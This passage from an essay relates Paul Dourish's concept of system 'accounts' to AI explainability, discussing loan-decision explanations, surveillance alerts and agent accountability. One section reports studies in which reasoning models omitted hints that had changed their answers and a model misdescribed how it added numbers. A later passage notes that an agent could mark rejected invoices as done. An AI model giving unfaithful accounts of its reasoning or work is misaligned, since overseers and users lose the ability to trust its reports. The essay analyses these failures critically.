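Dourish and David Redmiles were also developing a system to help people judge whether their computer was secure enough for a particular task, such as emailing a friend or submitting grades. It would monitor events across the computer and network, infer what they meant for security, and display the results as the user worked. For instance, if it found encryption software connected to the channel normally used for sending email, it could infer that the email was probably protected. His list of publications shows that work on security and visualisation continued until at least 2006.

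This is close to the disconnected strategy that Dourish criticised in 1995 for its unreliable inferences. But such systems could work with software whose developers had never heard of accounts, whereas Dourish's approach requires developers to build an account into each component. VaVoom shares this practical advantage because it runs unmodified Java programs.

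## Accounts and the explanation of AI systems

Few documented links connect Dourish's accounts to research on explaining AI. Most are through work on context-aware systems, which sense things like who is in a room and act on what they infer.

Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), criticised a design for context-aware systems in which some components did the sensing and inferring while separate applications acted on the results. They objected that these applications can't explain their own actions, because they have no information about how the other components made their inferences. For example, if a system at a conference infers that two people want to share their notes, those people may wish to know whether it relied on infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or on radio, which can also detect someone in the next room.

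Bellotti and Edwards cited Dourish's 1997 chapter once, for the claim that users can govern a context-aware system only if they can understand it. They called this property intelligibility and said a system should be able to show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Their framework treated user control as a separate principle, whereas Dourish wanted users to exercise control through the system's account of its own behaviour. They also used "accountability" mainly for users' responsibility to one another, which requires a system to disclose who is doing what. The single citation probably understates Dourish's influence, since Bellotti had worked with him in the early 1990s and both authors thanked him for comments on their drafts.

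By 2018 Dourish's work had a small place in the large literature on explanation. *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. It mentions Dourish among researchers who wanted systems to give accounts of their behaviour, but it doesn't discuss causal connection. The map suggests one reason his influence on AI research was limited. Work on interpretable machine learning had developed largely apart from research on human-computer interaction, where he published, and machine learning researchers mostly tested their interpretability methods on standard datasets and not on users.

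Neyland (2016), in *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, went back to Garfinkel instead. Neyland followed a €2.8 million European project to build a surveillance system for an airport and a railway that would show and store less video. One rule raised an alert if a person and a bag moved apart, one of them stayed still, and they remained, say, 10 metres apart for 60 seconds. Security staff would see a text alert instead of a bank of screens, click on it for a few seconds of video, and decide whether the alert mattered. Neyland studied how such alerts would become part of how staff made sense of the station or airport. The theoretical discussion cites Dourish only as further reading on Garfinkel's idea. It draws more on Button, who had written with Wes Sharrock about how people make their actions recognisable to colleagues as competent work.

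### What an algorithm can't tell you

Dourish returned to related questions in 2016 in *Algorithms and their others*, where he asked what people can learn about a system by examining its algorithm. He did not cite his papers on accounts. Computer scientists use "algorithm" to mean an abstract description of a procedure, such as a way of sorting numbers. A program that carries out the procedure also has to read files, contact servers, check for errors and respond when a user interrupts it. Dourish pointed out that much of a program's code does this surrounding work. The photocopier and file-copying failures also arose in this surrounding work, so the user could not have learned what had reached the server from a published copying algorithm.

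The algorithm may also be hard to find in the running system. For example, the method that prevents congestion on the Internet governs two computers at once, and they often run code from different organisations. An algorithm's effect also depends on the hardware. Trying every possible password was once too slow to be practical, but on modern machines the same algorithm easily breaks simple password systems.

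Data make the largest difference. Activists in the Occupy Wall Street movement suspected Twitter of censorship because their protest never became a "trending topic". Twitter's engineers denied it but couldn't explain the result. They knew how the algorithm weighed different properties of tweets, but they couldn't reconstruct the mass of tweets it had been weighing, which changed by the minute. Dourish concluded that explaining the algorithm is not enough to account for what happens in the system.

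This fits Dourish's earlier view, with Button, that a system's account of its behaviour should be produced as it runs. It also suggests a remedy he did not pursue. If Twitter's software had recorded each topic's score as it ranked them, the engineers could at least have shown where the protest fell short, and by how much.

Machine learning adds to the difficulty of explaining AI systems. Drawing on Jenna Burrell, Dourish noted that algorithms can be opaque because companies keep them secret, because few people have the training to read them, or because they work on statistical patterns that have no human names. An outside audit can overcome secrecy, but he thought it would fail to explain the patterns. A program that learns to read handwriting from thousands of examples has no concept of the alphabet for an auditor to find. He was also cautious about European proposals for a right to an explanation,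 because another algorithm would have to generate the explanation, and someone could then ask how to explain that second algorithm.

### Advice for people refused a loan

One way out of this regress is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Singh, Dourish and colleagues later took this approach to AI in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), which studied explanations of lending decisions. In one scenario, a model refuses a loan to Evan, who earns $30,000. A counterfactual explanation is that the model would have approved the loan if he had earned more than $42,000. Evan learns from this what would have to be different, but not how to bring it about. A directive explanation adds something he could do, such as finding a second job.

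They defined a directive explanation as a set of six items (*x*, *c*, *π*, *f*, *y*, *y′*). The model is *f*, Evan's present details are *x*, and the refusal is *y* = *f*(*x*). The counterfactual *c* is a version of his details for which the model gives the result he wants, *y′* = *f*(*c*), and *π* is a plan of action that leads from *x* to *c*. Each action can have a cost and a chance of failing, so the best plan for one applicant may be useless to another.

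In an online study, 54 people acted as loan officers and ranked three explanations in each of 15 scenarios. Of their 810 first choices, 49 per cent went to explanations with a specific action, 26 per cent to those with a general direction such as "reduce your total debt", and 25 per cent to the counterfactual alone. Participants were evenly divided in Evan's case, where many found it condescending to tell him to get a better job.

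Singh, Miller and colleagues, again including Dourish, developed seven questions for rating how actionable an explanation is and tested them with 165 people (*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, 2024). Participants who compared explanations in pairs judged specific advice more actionable than counterfactuals. Other participants used the seven questions to rate explanations of loan decisions. Their ratings of the two types did not differ significantly on five of the questions, including whether the explanation helped them identify a feasible action. Specific advice had its clearest advantage in breaking an action into steps.

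Both studies recorded opinions about imaginary cases, so they can't show whether anyone would get a loan by following the advice. Neither cites Dourish's work on accounts. Both share its aim of helping people decide what to do next, but the advice doesn't come from the system. Singh and colleagues took the actions from financial-advice websites and wrote the explanations by hand, using the model only to find the point at which its decision would change.

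### Which AI explanations would count as accounts

Dourish's 1995 definition gives two tests for these methods: the system must offer the description itself, and the description must be causally connected to what the system does. Dourish does not compare accounts with these methods in any of the papers above.

Evan's counterfactual fails the first test because the researchers found it from outside the model. They changed his income, held his other details fixed and ran the model again. This method works with almost any model and resembles the disconnected strategy of inferring from outward signs. It is more reliable than guessing from disk activity, because the researchers checked the answer against the model itself.

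The explanation could still mislead Evan. He has been in his job for five years, and if he changes employer to earn more, his time in the job goes back to zero and the model might refuse him for that instead. The lender might also replace the model before he reapplies. Dourish's constructed consistency required a system to behave as its account says whenever someone acts on that account. For Evan, this would mean that the lender had to honour the $42,000 figure for a stated period.

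A language model's description of its own reasoning passes Dourish's first test, since the model produces it. Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 give reason to doubt that it passes the second, which requires a causal connection between the account and the behaviour. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied models that write out their working before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The written working has some causal role, because a model reads it while composing the answer. But in most of these cases a reader would have seen an argument for the answer and no mention of the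 hint that had changed it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1.

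This is like the copier whose account describes it as handling one sheet at a time. Someone who only wants the sum will never notice the difference, and the model's description might pass on a generous reading of Dourish's rule about observable states. But the description is inaccurate, not just imprecise, because it names the wrong method. It would mislead anyone who used it to judge which sums the model was likely to get wrong.

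The tracing itself comes closer to causal connection. Researchers can find patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress them and see the output change. However, they extract these patterns with separate tools, and the model's output to users doesn't include them. Researchers also choose the names for the patterns. In 2016 Dourish warned that people tend to find the categories they expected in large bodies of data, and the same could happen here. Changing a pattern and watching the result gives some protection against this.

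A third Anthropic study combined the two approaches by testing whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been inserted. The correct reports are good evidence that the model's internal state caused them, because Lindsey controlled that state. But the model missed the concept too often for users to rely on its reports.

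Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the percentages don't measure current systems. The experiments do show that a system's fluent description of its own behaviour can be wrong about the process that produced it, and that researchers need to look inside the model or change its input to check the description.

### Learned structure and designed software

These results point to a more basic objection, which is that Dourish's method of drawing an inherent structure from experience with many similar components is hard to apply to neural networks. A copier's engineers can describe it in terms of sheets, copies and printing order because they designed it to work that way, and they can connect the description to the machine because they build both. But nobody chose the intermediate steps by which a neural network adds two numbers. Researchers have to discover those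 steps after training, and further training may change them.

The objection doesn't apply to every system that learns. Abdul and colleagues distinguish "glass box" models, which people can interpret directly, from methods that fit a simpler model to the behaviour of an opaque one. The lending model that refused Evan was a logistic regression, which gives each detail a weight and adds up the results. Its designers chose that form, and only the weights were learned from past loans. Anyone with the weights can see exactly how much Evan's income counted against him.

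The study of addition shows that Dourish was too pessimistic in 2016 about what an audit could reveal, even for neural networks, because it found a structure that nobody had designed. But the study also reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. An account has to explain every state that a user can observe, so a method that works on some prompts, after expert study, falls far short of providing one.

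Dourish's idea applies much better to the ordinary software around a model. An AI agent is a model that acts through other programs, for example by sending email or editing files. The model chooses the actions, but conventional code checks whether the user has permitted each request, passes it on and stores the reply. Suppose a user asks an agent to enter 60 invoices into an accounting system, and the agent stops halfway. The surrounding code could report that the accounting system has confirmed 30 invoices, that the agent sent one more without receiving a reply, and that 29 remain. From this account, the user would know to check the unconfirmed invoice before restarting the job, which might otherwise enter it twice.

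She could also act through it, by removing invoices from the queue or withdrawing the agent's permission to make payments. The code would then block any payment, regardless of the model's output. This satisfies both of Dourish's tests without requiring anyone to understand the neural network.

It works only if the report comes from the stored replies. Many agents keep a task list that the model itself updates, and a model could mark an invoice as done when the accounting system had rejected it. Such a list is another self-description, with the weaknesses the experiments revealed. The surrounding code also can't explain why the model assigned an invoice to the wrong supplier. It can show the user the mistake and let her correct it, which may be all she needs then, but she still won't know whether to expect the same mistake tomorrow.

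Some evidence suggests that people expect to understand autonomous systems in this practical way. Nilsson explored scenarios about such systems in the home with 32 potential users, whose expectations centred partly on whether the systems' behaviour would be legible and accountable.

Bellotti and Edwards offered a rule for how much control to give users, and it suits agents well. If there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system can act, provided she can easily correct it. If there is significant doubt, it should ask her to confirm, and if it has no basis for a guess, it should offer her a choice. They argued that automatic correction in Microsoft Word irritated users because it used only the first of these approaches. Their rule is based on the degree of doubt about the user's wishes, not on how much harm a mistake would do, yet an irreversible payment may deserve confirmation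 even when there is hardly any doubt.

### Helping users and assigning responsibility

The user discussed so far is someone deciding what to do next, but much recent interest in explaining AI has a different purpose. Abdul and colleagues found that research on fair and accountable algorithms had moved from winning individual users' trust towards holding systems to account on behalf of society.

An explanation can serve one purpose and fail at another. Evan can use the $42,000 figure to plan his next application, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about whether the lender discriminates, because it doesn't show what other applicants had to earn. She needs the records of many decisions, which would be of little help to Evan, and the names of those who approved the model and those who could have overruled it.

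Neyland tried to connect the two purposes in the surveillance project, writing "account-able" for Garfinkel's sense and "accountable" for openness to outside questioning. Neyland would study how the system came to make sense of a scene, then report to an ethics board, whose members could question the findings. Neyland hoped that detailed knowledge of the system in use would prompt better questions than a copy of its rules would. Neyland found the two purposes hard to combine, and was wary of any single official account because it might make a system look settled while its designers were still changing it.

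The two purposes also need different kinds of record. The user with the invoices benefits from a two-way connection, because she can change the job by changing the account. An investigator who later asks why the agent paid the wrong supplier needs a record that nobody can change, so a log file, with its one-way link to the program, is a better fit. If designers gave an agent only an editable account, a user who corrected its list of tasks could erase the evidence of what it had been about to do.
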